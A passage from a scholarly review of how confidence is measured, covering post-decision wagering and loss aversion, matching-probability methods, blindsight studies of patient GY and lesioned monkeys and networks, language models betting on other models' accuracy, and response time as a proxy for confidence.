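A larger bet is better if the part in square brackets is positive, and a smaller bet is better if it is negative. It is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 0.50 when L is 1, meaning losses and gains count equally, and 0.67 when L is 2. A person who is 60% sure of an answer should therefore bet 2 units in the first case and 1 unit in the second, though her confidence is the same.

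Betting has a further problem when L is 1. With two possible answers, people pick the one that seems more likely, so they never estimate p to be below 0.50. Someone who doesn't mind losses therefore never has a reason to bet low. Colin Clifford and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that always betting high is the best strategy whether or not a person is conscious of what she knows. Few people follow it. Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues wrote in *Measuring consciousness* (2010) that Schurger and Sher had reported only 2 of more than 100 participants doing so, even with encouragement to bet high.

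Clifford and colleagues also showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's behaviour using the same evidence for his answers and his bets. A rough calculation shows how this is possible. An unbiased observer who is right 70% of the time has a d' of about 1.05. If he uses all the evidence behind his answers when he bets, and bets high only when his chance of being right exceeds 73% (an L of about 2.7), he will bet high after 48% of his right answers, just as GY did.

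GY may have bet high after 48% of his right answers because he knew how good each answer was but disliked losing. Or he may have had no idea and bet high on a random half of the trials. Distinguishing these explanations requires his bets on wrong answers too, since he would bet high after about 24% of them in the first case and about 48% in the second.

Persaud replies that wagering requires no assumption about which evidence people use to bet. If GY used the same evidence to answer and to bet, he chose profitably when answering but unprofitably when betting. Persaud finds this hard to explain unless GY was unaware, but loss aversion explains it. When answering, GY only had to pick the likelier option, however small the difference, whereas he would raise his bet only if his chance of winning was high enough to outweigh his dislike of losing.

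Persaud has a better defence, which is to compare GY's bets when he consciously saw the pattern with his bets when he didn't. He bet high when he saw it, and he presumably disliked losses just as much then. But this comparison is fair only if he was equally accurate in both conditions. A clearly seen pattern would have raised his confidence above almost any threshold for betting high.

### What happens when the stakes change

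In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested the objection by changing the stakes while keeping the task the same. They flashed four letters and then covered them with a mask, and 13 people judged whether the letters formed a word, then bet on their answer. The low bet was always 50p, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. The experimenters settled one randomly chosen bet from each block with real money.

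Fleming and Dolan's model also assumes that, as the sums grow, the pleasure of winning levels off faster than the pain of losing. The threshold therefore rises with the stakes, whereas with a fixed L it would stay the same. Suppose losing £1 feels twice as bad as winning £1 feels good. A person then needs to be 67% sure to prefer betting £1 to not betting. If winning £10 feels 8 times as good as winning £1, but losing £10 feels 10 times as bad as losing £1, they need to be 71% sure to prefer betting £10.

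When the high bet was larger, people chose it after fewer of their right answers, even for the most visible strings, as the model predicted. Their d' for telling words from non-words did not change. In the best-fitting version of the model, losses weighed 2.74 times as much as gains on average, with individual values from 1.94 to 4.53. The average is close to the L of 2.7 in the calculation for GY, but they aren't strictly the same quantity because Fleming and Dolan's model also includes the levelling off.

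Most of the effect was a change of criterion. Researchers could correct for that change alone by comparing bets on right and wrong answers. But for the least visible strings, type-2 d' also fell, from 0.91 with a £1 high bet to 0.50 with a £10 one. The stricter criterion is unlikely to explain this, since the model predicted that it would raise type-2 d' slightly. Large stakes seem to have made people worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, at least when the task was hard. Studies of unconscious perception often use stimuli that are this hard to see.

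People also differ in how much they dislike losing. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, repeated the letter-string task with two groups of students. For each answer, 40 students bet one or two sweets, and 30 said whether they were guessing or sure. The first group bet only one sweet 63% of the time, while the second said they were guessing 46% of the time. High-confidence answers were more accurate than low-confidence ones in both groups, by 10.5 percentage points for bets and 15.2 for verbal reports. The difference between these gaps was not significant, but the data make it unlikely that bets were better by more than 2 points.

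Dienes and Seth asked some of the students how much they would pay for a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of a prize. Among 30 students who placed bets, those who offered less for the ticket, and so seemed more averse to risk, also showed less awareness as measured by their bets, with a correlation of 0.52. Among 20 students who gave verbal reports, there was no significant correlation. The groups were small, but the two correlations differed significantly.

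### Betting without losses

Dienes and Seth then removed the possibility of loss. In their no-loss gambling method, a student first judged whether a string followed the rule. The experimenter and the student shuffled two cards, marked "SWEET" and "NO SWEET", and the student picked one without looking. The student then chose whether to bet on the judgment or on the card, winning a sweet if the bet succeeded and losing nothing if it failed.

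A bet on the card wins half the time, and a bet on the judgment wins the same prize with probability p. A student who wants a sweet should bet on her judgment whenever p is above 0.50, however much she dislikes losing. The experimenters told students to choose the card if they had no preference. A student who says "I'm guessing" may still have a hunch, but one who chooses the card is treating her judgment as no better than chance.

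The 30 students in this experiment bet on the card only 28% of the time, and their attitude to risk was unrelated to how well their bets tracked their accuracy. When they chose the card, their judgments were still right 58% of the time, significantly more than half. So there is still evidence of unconscious knowledge in this task with a fairer bet, but for far fewer answers than the low bets had suggested.

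No-loss gambling only shows whether someone's confidence is above or below 50%. Matching probability extends the same idea to the whole scale. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, used it as follows:

1. The person answers a question and receives a ticket that wins a prize if the answer is right.
2. She names the lowest chance of winning at which she would swap this ticket for a lottery ticket with the same prize. This is her reported confidence.
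3. A computer draws a number at random.
4. If the number is below her report, she keeps her ticket and wins if her answer is right. If it is above her report, she gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals that number.

Suppose she believes her answer has a 70% chance of being right. If she reports 50% and the computer draws 60, she gets a 60% chance of the prize instead of 70%. If she reports 90% and the computer draws 80, she keeps her 70% chance when she could have had 80%. If the number drawn isn't between her belief and her report, the false report makes no difference. So she does best by reporting 70%. This doesn't depend on how she feels about risk, because both options are chances of winning the same prize.

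However, the penalty for a false report can be very small. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, she wins 74.5% of the time by reporting her true confidence of 70%, and 72.5% of the time by reporting either 50% or 90%. Massoni and colleagues gave participants only a weak incentive to be honest. They drew numbers from 40 to 100 and offered a prize of 10 cents, so misreporting by 20 points would have cost a participant about a third of a cent on average.

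### Comparing the methods

Massoni and colleagues had 113 students judge which of two circles contained more dots and report their confidence using one of three methods. One group used matching probability, and another gave ratings from 0 to 100. The third chose from a list of paired payments, one for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. At one end, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one nothing. Further down, the pair paid 7.5 cents whether the answer was right or wrong, which was the best choice for someone who thought her chance of being right was 50%. The list follows the quadratic scoring rule, under which people who care only about their average winnings do best by choosing the pair that matches their true confidence.

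The researchers used each person's accuracy to predict how confident an ideal observer would be, then compared that prediction with the confidence each method measured.

| Method | Answers at exactly 50% or 100% | Distance from predicted spread of confidence | Correlation between actual and predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probability | 26% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Simple rating | 33% | 0.81 | 0.29 |
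| Paired payments | 65% | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Matching probability came closest to the predictions. The paired payments did worst, because people chose 50% and 100% far too often. Fear of losing could explain the answers at 50%, where the payment was certain, but not the answers at 100%, which made up 40% of the total.

The advantage of matching probability over simple ratings is less clear than the table suggests. Many people who gave ratings left the scale at its starting point of 75%, and a different starting point might have brought the ratings closer to the predictions. The difference between the correlations of 0.36 and 0.29 was not significant. All three methods gave an average AUROC about 0.06 or 0.07 below that of the ideal observer, so none was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Matching probability mainly improved the spread of people's confidence over the scale.

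Sandberg and colleagues compared wagers with confidence ratings and reports of visual experience. They showed people a circle, square, diamond or triangle for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and asked them to name it. One group of 12 described how clearly they had seen the shape, another rated their confidence, and a third bet between €5 and €20 in imaginary money. When people gave the lowest response on their scale, they were right 27.9% of the time with visibility reports, 36.6% with confidence ratings and 42.0% with bets, compared with 25% by chance. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that wagers missed more of people's conscious knowledge than confidence ratings did, and that visibility reports missed the least.

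Another explanation is that the lowest responses meant different things. There were four possible shapes, so someone could be 42% sure of an answer and still think it was probably wrong. If the bets paid even odds, as in the original method, that person should bet only €5, even if they knew their chances exactly and didn't mind losing. The same reasoning explains why people rarely bet €10 or €15, since they should bet the maximum if they expect to win and the minimum otherwise. The experiment is good evidence that a low bet doesn't mean "I saw nothing", but weaker evidence that people who bet hide what they know.

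People can also become bolder when they bet without real stakes. In *Putting post-decision wagering to the test* (Versteeg and Steendijk, 2019), 71 biomedical students took a physiology test that didn't count towards their grade. For each answer, 29 students bet one to five points and the others rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Before the lesson, students who bet staked the maximum on 43.8% of their right answers and 25.5% of their wrong ones. Some of them said they would go "all in" even when they weren't sure. Students who rated their confidence gave the top rating to 16.3% of their right answers and 6% of their wrong ones. These figures give a type-2 d' of about 0.5 for the bets and 0.6 for the ratings, so the students who bet were much bolder, but their bets were no better than the ratings at separating right answers from wrong ones.

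### When a language model places the bet

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three language models bet a fictional currency, LLMCoin, on whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. The bets therefore expressed confidence in predictions about other models, not in the bettors' own answers. Each bettor began with a million coins, could stake from 1 to 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and was told to finish with as many coins as possible.

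Predictions with larger bets were more often right. Those with bets of up to 1,000 coins were correct 74% of the time, and those with bets of at least 40,000 coins were correct in 168 of 170 cases. In a control condition, the models made the same predictions without betting and were right 79.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% when they bet, not a significant difference. Todasco concludes that the bets signaled confidence in a way that a plain "yes" or "no" does not. But the control condition did not include confidence ratings, so the study can't show whether betting reveals confidence better than asking.

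Part of the link between stakes and accuracy may also come from the betting rules. The models made 150 bets in each of four rounds and could not stake more than they owned, so in the first round they could stake at most 6,667 coins per prediction on average. By the fourth, they had won enough to stake about 29,000. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds, as they saw which models had answered correctly. Larger bets would therefore have been accurate more often even if the models had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round and only raised it between rounds.

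Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared bets with other ways of asking. Their models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts, asking for a probability in some and a decision in others. They framed the same decision in three ways. A model might have to act if the probability was above 33%, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to accept a bet at 2 to 1. Someone who maximised the expected payoff would act on the same cases in all three versions.

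Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference. For them, the researchers could infer a single number per case from some of the responses and use it to predict the others well. The probabilities these models stated were a relatively good measure of that number. So betting may reveal little about the strongest models' confidence that asking doesn't, at least on questions like these.

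The reluctance of the weaker models resembles loss aversion, but it need not have the same cause. A person who loses £10 has less to spend after the experiment, whereas a model that loses 10,000 LLMCoin only receives a prompt showing a lower balance. The model may bet cautiously because it learned from text in which people bet cautiously. Raising the stakes in the prompt wouldn't show whether the model is loss-averse or imitating people, since imitation would also make it more careful. A loss would have a lasting effect on the model only if its developers used the results of its bets to train it.

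In these experiments, then, a bet is another form of stated confidence, given in response to a differently worded prompt. The wording can still matter. The Qwen2.5 models described earlier passed on about a quarter of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence, even though the points had no value to them.

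## What does blindsight show about choices without confidence?

We can't tell from GY's bets how much he knew about his own answers, because he may simply have disliked losing. Researchers have tested him and other people with blindsight in many other ways, and the results are relevant to whether someone can choose well without any sense that the choice is good.

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Each side of V1 handles the opposite half of the visual field, so people who lose one side say they are blind in that half. But some signals from the eyes bypass V1. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) cites brain scans of 17 people with V1 damage. Among them, everyone with blindsight still had a connection from a relay station deep in the brain to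 an area that processes motion.

DB, the first blindsight patient whom researchers studied closely, had damage to his right V1 and said he saw nothing on his left. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights there and asked him to guess where they were. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (Overgaard and Mogensen, 2014) reports that his eye movements matched the lights' positions only weakly, but that he pointed to them much more accurately. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance. But *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) notes that he fell to chance when the shapes had lines at the same angles, so he had probably recognised the X by its slanting lines.

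GY lost nearly all of his left V1 at the age of eight. In one experiment, a black circle flashed during the first or second of two short intervals, and he had to say which. When he knew where the circle would appear, he was right on 97% to 98% of trials at two locations, but he reported being aware of the circle on only 62% to 65%. In other conditions, he detected the circles well but reported no awareness of them.

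One interpretation is that the information behind these choices is unconscious, or at least unavailable to the processes that produce confidence. Overgaard and Phillips defend another, that patients have conscious but very poor vision, so unlike normal sight that they hesitate to call it seeing.

### How caution can look like blindness

A person needs a criterion to say whether a light appeared, but not to choose which of two intervals contained it, because they can pick the interval with more evidence. Someone with a very high criterion can therefore say "no" when asked about each interval separately and still choose the right one.

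Ko and Lau proposed in 2012 that people with blindsight fail to adjust their criterion after the injury. Suppose that before the injury, the evidence curve for a light is centred six standard deviations above the curve for a blank, with the criterion halfway between them, at three. The injury weakens the signal, leaving the centres two standard deviations apart, but the criterion stays at three. The person now says "yes" to about 16% of lights and 0.1% of blanks. Yet with this separation, a d' of 2, the person can still pick which of two intervals contained the light 92% of the time. The criterion measure c has risen from 0 to 2.

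GY is cautious when he has to say yes or no. Phillips reports that Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured his response bias, c, at about 2 in that task, but at about 0 in forced choice. It was also about 0 when they told him to guess whenever he didn't see a stimulus.

Ko and Lau attribute the caution to poor metacognition, in which the patient's brain misjudges how strong its own signals now are. They chose to explain patients' behaviour rather than their experience, because experience is hard to define. *Deflating inflation* objects that they assume, without argument, that this behaviour shows what patients experience. The objection is fair, because an outdated criterion could either keep a weak signal from becoming conscious or make a patient reluctant to report a faint experience.

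### Forced choice against yes-no detection

If caution were the whole explanation, GY's sensitivity (d') should be the same in both kinds of task after correcting for an advantage of forced choice. In forced choice, people can compare two intervals, which raises d' by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, in the standard model.

Azzopardi and Cowey made this comparison in 1997. For stationary patterns, GY was more sensitive in forced choice than his yes-no answers predicted, even after the correction. People with normal sight showed no such gap, and neither did GY when Azzopardi and Cowey tested him with moving patterns in 1998. So a cautious criterion alone could explain why he denied seeing movement, but not why he denied seeing stationary patterns.

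Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, looked for the same gap in two macaques after surgeons removed their left V1. In the forced-choice task, a target appeared in one of two places and the monkey earned juice by looking at it. In the yes-no task, some trials had no target, and on those the monkey had to keep its eyes still. Both tasks used the same targets in the same session. For comparison, the researchers showed very faint targets on the monkeys' normal side.

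The researchers also used each monkey's forced-choice accuracy to estimate how often it should find the target in the yes-no task. A monkey that is right on 90% of forced choices has presumably located the target on 80% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. It should therefore look at the target on about 80% of the yes-no trials that have one.

| Monkey and target | Correct in forced choice | Expected in yes-no task | Actual in yes-no task |
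|---|---|---|---|
| T, affected side | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| A, affected side | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
| T, faint target on normal side | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| A, faint target on normal side | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The percentages alone could reflect a change of criterion. To test this, Yoshida and Isa varied how often a target appeared, which made the monkeys more or less ready to move their eyes, and calculated sensitivity from the hits and false alarms. Sensitivity on the affected side was still lower in the yes-no task than in forced choice, while on the normal side it did not differ significantly between the tasks. Unlike GY, who leaned towards "no", the monkeys leaned towards "yes" on the affected side, so caution cannot explain their missed targets.

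Yoshida and Isa conclude that the monkeys resemble GY, whose visual experience they describe as completely abolished. Their data don't support such a strong claim about the monkeys' experience, because a monkey's choices show which response it expects will earn it juice rather than what it sees.

An unstable criterion could also produce the gap. If the criterion varies from trial to trial as much as the evidence does, a true d' of 2 will look like 1.4 in a yes-no task, while forced choice is unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested this explanation themselves in 2001, and Phillips adopts it. A single conscious signal could then support both tasks, and the same explanation might apply to the monkeys. Phillips also points out that the √2 rule sometimes fails in people with normal sight.

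In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau ask why GY's criterion would be unstable only for stationary patterns. They suggest that people who consciously see a stimulus can use the experience to keep their criterion steady, and that GY sometimes saw movement but not stationary patterns. They say there is no evidence that GY has had more practice with movement on his blind side, which Phillips could offer as another explanation.

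### What patients report when the question changes

If patients have faint experiences that they are reluctant to report, they should report more of them when asked an easier question. Phillips cites an experiment in which GY was told to press a key whenever he saw a white spot on his blind side, and he hardly ever pressed it. When he was told to press it whenever he was "aware" of something, he responded to the same spots across large parts of the blind area.

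The number of possible answers can also matter. Overgaard and Mogensen describe GR, a 31-year-old woman with damage to her left V1. When she could answer only yes or no, she rarely said she saw figures in the upper right of her visual field, yet she identified them more often than chance. Her blindsight seemed to disappear when she used the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale instead. She reported many vague experiences in that area, and her accuracy rose with the clarity of her experience, as it did elsewhere. Overgaard and Mogensen argue more generally that experience comes in degrees, and that a yes-no question hides the lower ones.

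Another patient, SL, described many trials as guesses when she had two options for rating her experience, but as weak experiences when she had four. When she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance. Phillips treats this as support for his view. Michel and Lau point out that SL was at chance on four of her five tasks, yet reported awareness more than half the time. Much of the awareness she reported was therefore unrelated to how well she did on the tasks.

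They add that a patient may be aware that something appeared without being aware of the feature she needs to answer correctly. For example, she may notice that her eyes have moved and infer that there was a stimulus, without seeing its colour or direction. In that case, her awareness cannot explain her correct answers.

One possible answer, from Phillips's article, is that patients may need less information than the task seems to require. GY could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, and said that red gave him a stronger feeling. But he could no longer tell them apart when the patch was already there as he opened his eyes. In a similar test with red and blue, his accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. He seems to have noticed how much each patch stood out when it suddenly appeared, without seeing its colour. A faint impression of that kind would be enough to choose correctly, though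 the results don't show that the impression was conscious.

Michel and Lau's deeper objection is that a high c doesn't show that a patient saw something and was reluctant to say so. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but people don't constantly see faint elephants. The brain may therefore have a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which no experience occurs. If an injury pushed signals below that level, a patient who said "no" would be describing her experience accurately, but her c would be just as high as a reluctant patient's.

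Phillips considers this possibility but prefers the simpler theory, in which there is only one criterion, and it governs what people report. He also thinks that changing an instruction is more likely to change what GY says than what GY sees. Michel and Lau reply that some illusions change c by changing perception, which is independent evidence that a criterion can be perceptual. If they are right, a patient's high c does not show whether she is conscious of the stimulus.

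### Telling caution from lost insight

It is easier to test whether a patient's confidence tracks her accuracy. Suppose two people each have a d' of 2, so they get 84% of their answers right, but are highly confident about only 16% of their answers. The first is merely cautious and uses all her evidence. She is highly confident in 19% of her right answers and 1% of her wrong ones, and her M-ratio is 1. The second has lost all metacognitive sensitivity. She is highly confident in 16% of each, and her M-ratio is 0.

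Counting how often they express confidence therefore won't distinguish them, but comparing their right and wrong answers will.

Navindra Persaud and colleagues came close to this test with GY in 2011. They used weaker stimuli on his sighted side, so he was equally accurate on both sides. Michel and Lau report that he said he was aware of the stimulus on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side. He bet high equally often on both sides, but his high bets tracked his accuracy less well on the blind side.

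GY was as willing to bet on his blind side as on his sighted side, so he probably wasn't more loss averse on the blind side. But he almost always denied awareness there, so his bets and his awareness reports disagreed. Michel and Lau conclude that he knew he was doing well overall but couldn't tell which individual answers were good.

Phillips objects that, as with GY's earlier bets, the best strategy was to bet on every answer. He also argues that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal vision. A colour-blind person can tell from the position of a traffic light that it means stop, and may do as well as someone who sees the red. This could explain why GY was more cautious about reporting awareness on his blind side, but not why his bets tracked his accuracy less closely there. Those bets still appeared to track accuracy better than chance, which suggests that GY's insight was impaired but not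 absent.

In another experiment, GY had to choose the location where a striped pattern had not appeared. At high contrast he wrongly chose the pattern's location 62% of the time, nearly as often as when he was trying to find it (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that he had processed the pattern unconsciously and so couldn't use the information flexibly. Phillips suggests that GY chose the location with the stronger signal unless he was sure he saw something there, which was rare because his criterion for seeing was very high. That rule would produce the errors, but it doesn't explain why GY didn't avoid them by always choosing the location with the weaker signal. The unconscious account doesn't explain why information that can guide a slow, voluntary choice cannot also guide the opposite choice.

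### A lesion in an artificial network

*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split in artificial neural networks. Each network had one output that classified an image, for instance as a particular handwritten digit, and another that estimated the probability that this classification was right. The researchers trained both outputs together on images with varying contrast and noise.

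The researchers imitated damage to V1 by multiplying the activity in the first layer of the trained networks by 0.01. On average over 100 networks, d' stayed high but meta-d' fell to about zero, whereas the two were about equal in undamaged networks. Confidence also dropped sharply, but this alone doesn't explain the low meta-d', because the researchers set new cut-offs for high and low confidence after the damage. The confidence values for right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely, so no cut-off could have separated them.

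In networks that chose between two digits, the sign of a single internal quantity indicated which digit the network would choose, and the quantity's distance from zero closely matched the network's confidence. The networks had no separate unconscious system for making choices.

It is less obvious why the damage affected only one output. Shrinking the first layer's activity reduces the signal and the noise in the image together, which may be why d' survived. But if the damage had only shrunk the shared quantity, larger values would still have meant more reliable answers, and confidence would have remained informative once the cut-offs were reset. One possible explanation is that when a network's input varies very little, its outputs follow nearly straight lines. A straight line can be high for one digit and low for the other, which is enough to choose between them. Confidence has to be high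 for clear examples of both digits and low in between, which a straight line cannot do.

The simulation shows that good choices with uninformative confidence don't require a second, hidden system, which also matters for claims that language models know more than they state. The simulation doesn't show that the same thing happens in GY's brain, and it is not evidence about whether he has faint experiences, because the networks only classified images and estimated their own accuracy. GY's confidence seems to have kept some relation to his accuracy, and Webb and colleagues could reproduce this milder pattern too.

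The type of damage also mattered. When the researchers added random noise to the first layer instead of shrinking its activity, d' fell and confidence rose. Weak magnetic stimulation of V1 has had the same two effects in people.

A single shared quantity cannot easily explain every dissociation. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) had 450 people judge whether items followed a set of rules. They used some of each person's answers to identify people performing at chance, then examined those people's remaining answers. These were also no better than chance, yet people were more confident when they were right. If their confidence had come only from the evidence behind their choices, it should have been as uninformative as the choices.

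### When confidence shifts and experience doesn't

Michel and Lau mention confidence as a possible way to tell a perceptual criterion from a reporting one. They note that changes in perception usually shift confidence, while changes in the rewards for each answer need not. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues tested this idea in healthy people with the line-judging experiments described earlier. An illusion, uneven frequencies and uneven penalties all shifted confidence, but only the illusion changed the lengths people drew.

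The lines ranged from 370 to 430 pixels, and people compared them with a 400-pixel reference line. Each line appeared for half a second. People learned only afterwards whether they would judge it or redraw it, so they couldn't look at it differently for the two tasks. The researchers used the judgments to estimate the length at which each person was equally likely to answer "longer" or "shorter", and the length at which that person was least confident.

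The penalties moved both points. In the first experiment, people gave their answer and their confidence with a single key press, so a preference for the safer answer might have affected the confidence rating. In the second, they rated their confidence after answering, and their confidence still shifted, though the evidence that the penalties had an effect was weaker.

A shift in confidence therefore doesn't by itself show that experience has changed, but comparing its size with the shift in choices may help. The illusion moved the point of lowest confidence roughly 2 to 11 pixels further than the point of equal choice. The other two manipulations moved the point of equal choice further than the point of lowest confidence, by roughly 3 to 9 pixels for frequencies and 7 to 16 for penalties. This analysis was exploratory and involved only people with normal sight. If the pattern holds in blindsight,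 researchers could ask GY to report what he "sees" and then what he is "aware of", and measure how far his answers and his confidence each shift. If his answers shifted more than his confidence, that would suggest, as Phillips argues, that the new wording changed what he was willing to report and not what he experienced.

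## Can response time stand in for confidence?

Penalties alone can shift people's confidence ratings. Researchers who distrust ratings, or who never collected any, sometimes treat fast answers as confident ones instead. For example, researchers had inferred from response times that people are more likely to repeat a choice they made confidently. Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* by having 34 people compare clouds of moving dots and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. People were more likely to repeat fast choices, and also choices they had given high confidence ratings, so both measures led to the same conclusion. Whether that holds in other experiments depends on why people are usually more confident in their fast answers.

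### Gathering evidence until there is enough

In evidence accumulation models, a decision takes time because a person keeps sampling noisy evidence and adding it up. The best known is the drift-diffusion model. A running total starts at zero, midway between two boundaries that stand for the two possible answers, and the person responds when the total reaches either one. *Semantic influences on object detection* writes the change in the total, y, over a short time dt as:

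dy = v dt + noise

The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, and it is higher when the evidence is clearer. The noise averages zero, but it sometimes carries the total to the wrong boundary, which produces an error. Cautious people set their boundaries further apart.

If the boundaries lie at +a and −a, and the noise has a variance of s² per second, formulas in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* give the results:

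accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows.

| Case | Drift rate (v) | Boundary (a) | Noise (s²) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Weaker evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Higher boundary | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 95% | 1.36 s |
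| More noise | 1 | 1 | 2 | 73% | 0.46 s |

Weaker evidence makes answers slower and less accurate. In an experiment that mixes easy and hard trials, slow answers tend to come from the hard ones, so it makes sense to be less confident in slow answers.

In this simple model, if all the trials are equally hard, an answer that takes three seconds is as likely to be right as one that takes a third of a second. Response time becomes informative about accuracy when trials vary in difficulty and people don't know how good their evidence is. Suppose the boundary is at 1 and the drift rate is 2 on half the trials (the easy ones) and 0.5 on the rest. Easy trials then produce 66% of the answers given after 0.3 seconds, but only 7% of those given after 2 seconds. The early answers have a 90% chance of being right and the late ones 75%, although the total evidence is the same in both cases.

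### Adding time without adding evidence

*Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) tested whether people use time in this way. Six people judged whether dots were moving up or down and answered by looking at one of two bars. Where they looked along the bar showed their confidence. A single eye movement gave both the answer and the confidence rating, so evidence arriving after the choice could not affect the rating. People were less confident in slower answers when motion strength was the same, and less confident about weaker motion when response time was the same.

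Five of the six were also more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger. Signal detection theory usually predicts the opposite, because the evidence for a wrong answer should be only just past the criterion when motion is strong. Decision time could explain this result, since people decide sooner when motion is strong, even when they are wrong.

Response time cannot be the only cue to confidence, because the strength of the motion mattered too. Kiani and colleagues therefore used a model in which two running totals, one for each answer, race to a boundary. The winning total is always at its boundary when the person responds, but confidence is higher when the losing total is far behind than when it is close.

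Slow answers might have had lower confidence only because they were less accurate. To separate time from accuracy, the researchers tried to lengthen decisions without changing the overall evidence. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the preceding 160 milliseconds of motion backwards, which roughly cancelled what people had just seen. Decisions took 223 milliseconds longer on average. Accuracy didn't change detectably, though the pooled data could only have revealed a change of about 4.5 percentage points or more. Confidence fell significantly in four of the five people tested, by about as much as expected from the longer decision times.

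This is good evidence that time affects confidence, but the reversed motion also pointed towards the other answer, and that conflict could have lowered confidence by itself. Kiani and colleagues also acknowledge that noise in the brain would have kept building up during the reversal. They don't know whether their conclusion extends to slower, more complex decisions.

### When speed is misleading

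A higher boundary makes answers slower but more accurate. If an experimenter asks for speed, people lower their boundaries, and their answers become faster, less accurate and less confident. So the faster answers within each block of trials can be the more confident ones, even though the faster block has lower confidence overall. Likewise, a hasty person can be faster but less confident than a cautious one. People may also change more than their boundaries, since *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* reports effects that don't fit a model in which only the boundary changes.

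More noise makes the total reach a boundary sooner, often by luck. In the table, doubling the noise lowers accuracy as much as halving the drift rate does, but makes decisions faster instead of slower. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, added noise to a moving display and found that both people and monkeys decided faster and with greater confidence. Response time matched confidence, but in such a case both can be poor guides to accuracy.

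The prospect of losing money can make people slower and less confident. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* (Ting, Palminteri and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments in which 108 people learned by trial and error which of two symbols was the better choice. With some pairs of symbols they could only win money, and with others they could only lose it. People learned equally well from both, but they were less confident about the losing pairs in all six experiments and slower with them in five, by about 151 milliseconds in the first. They might have become less confident because they noticed that they were slow.

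To test this, the researchers changed three of the experiments so that people saw the symbols first and learned only later which key selected which symbol. In one of these, losses lowered confidence by about 7 percentage points but slowed the key press by only 3 milliseconds, which was not significant. Ting and colleagues conclude that the effects on confidence and response time are partly separable. However, they started the clock only when they revealed the keys. By then people had had at least two seconds to decide, and the researchers did not measure how much of that time people used. The result shows that confidence can fall without slower movement, but losses may still have slowed the decision itself.

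The second experiment is better evidence on that point, because its response times included the time people took to decide. Losses lowered confidence by 8.3 points, and by 7.1 points after the researchers adjusted for response time. The average correlation between response time and confidence was −0.41, the strongest of the six experiments, but response time still accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in confidence.

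### How much ratings add

Weidemann and Kahana (2016), in *Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times*, measured how much a researcher would lose by recording response times instead of confidence ratings. They had 171 people study lists of words, say whether each test word had been on a list, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The AUROC, which here is the probability that a studied word ranks above an unstudied one, was about 0.87 based on the yes or no answers alone. Ranking the words within each answer by confidence added about 0.06, while ranking them by response time added about 0.02.

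Response times therefore recovered about a third of what the ratings added. Weidemann and Kahana emphasise that people whose ratings were more informative also tended to have more informative response times, with correlations of 0.45 for "yes" answers and 0.56 for "no" answers.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from fast guesses. In some sessions, faster answers were less likely to be right, and the sessions of this kind that the researchers examined had many quick errors. Someone who has just guessed can give a low rating, but their response time shows only that they answered quickly. Speed also depended on which answer people gave. Wrong "yes" answers took 943 milliseconds on average and right "no" answers took 967, so a researcher who ranked all the answers by speed alone would have placed many errors above correct answers.

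### Models of choice, time and confidence

Some recent models predict choices, response times and confidence together. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, proposed one called dynaViTE, short for "dynamical visibility, time, and evidence". Its formula for confidence is:

confidence = [w × evidence for the choice + (1 − w) × visibility] / time^λ

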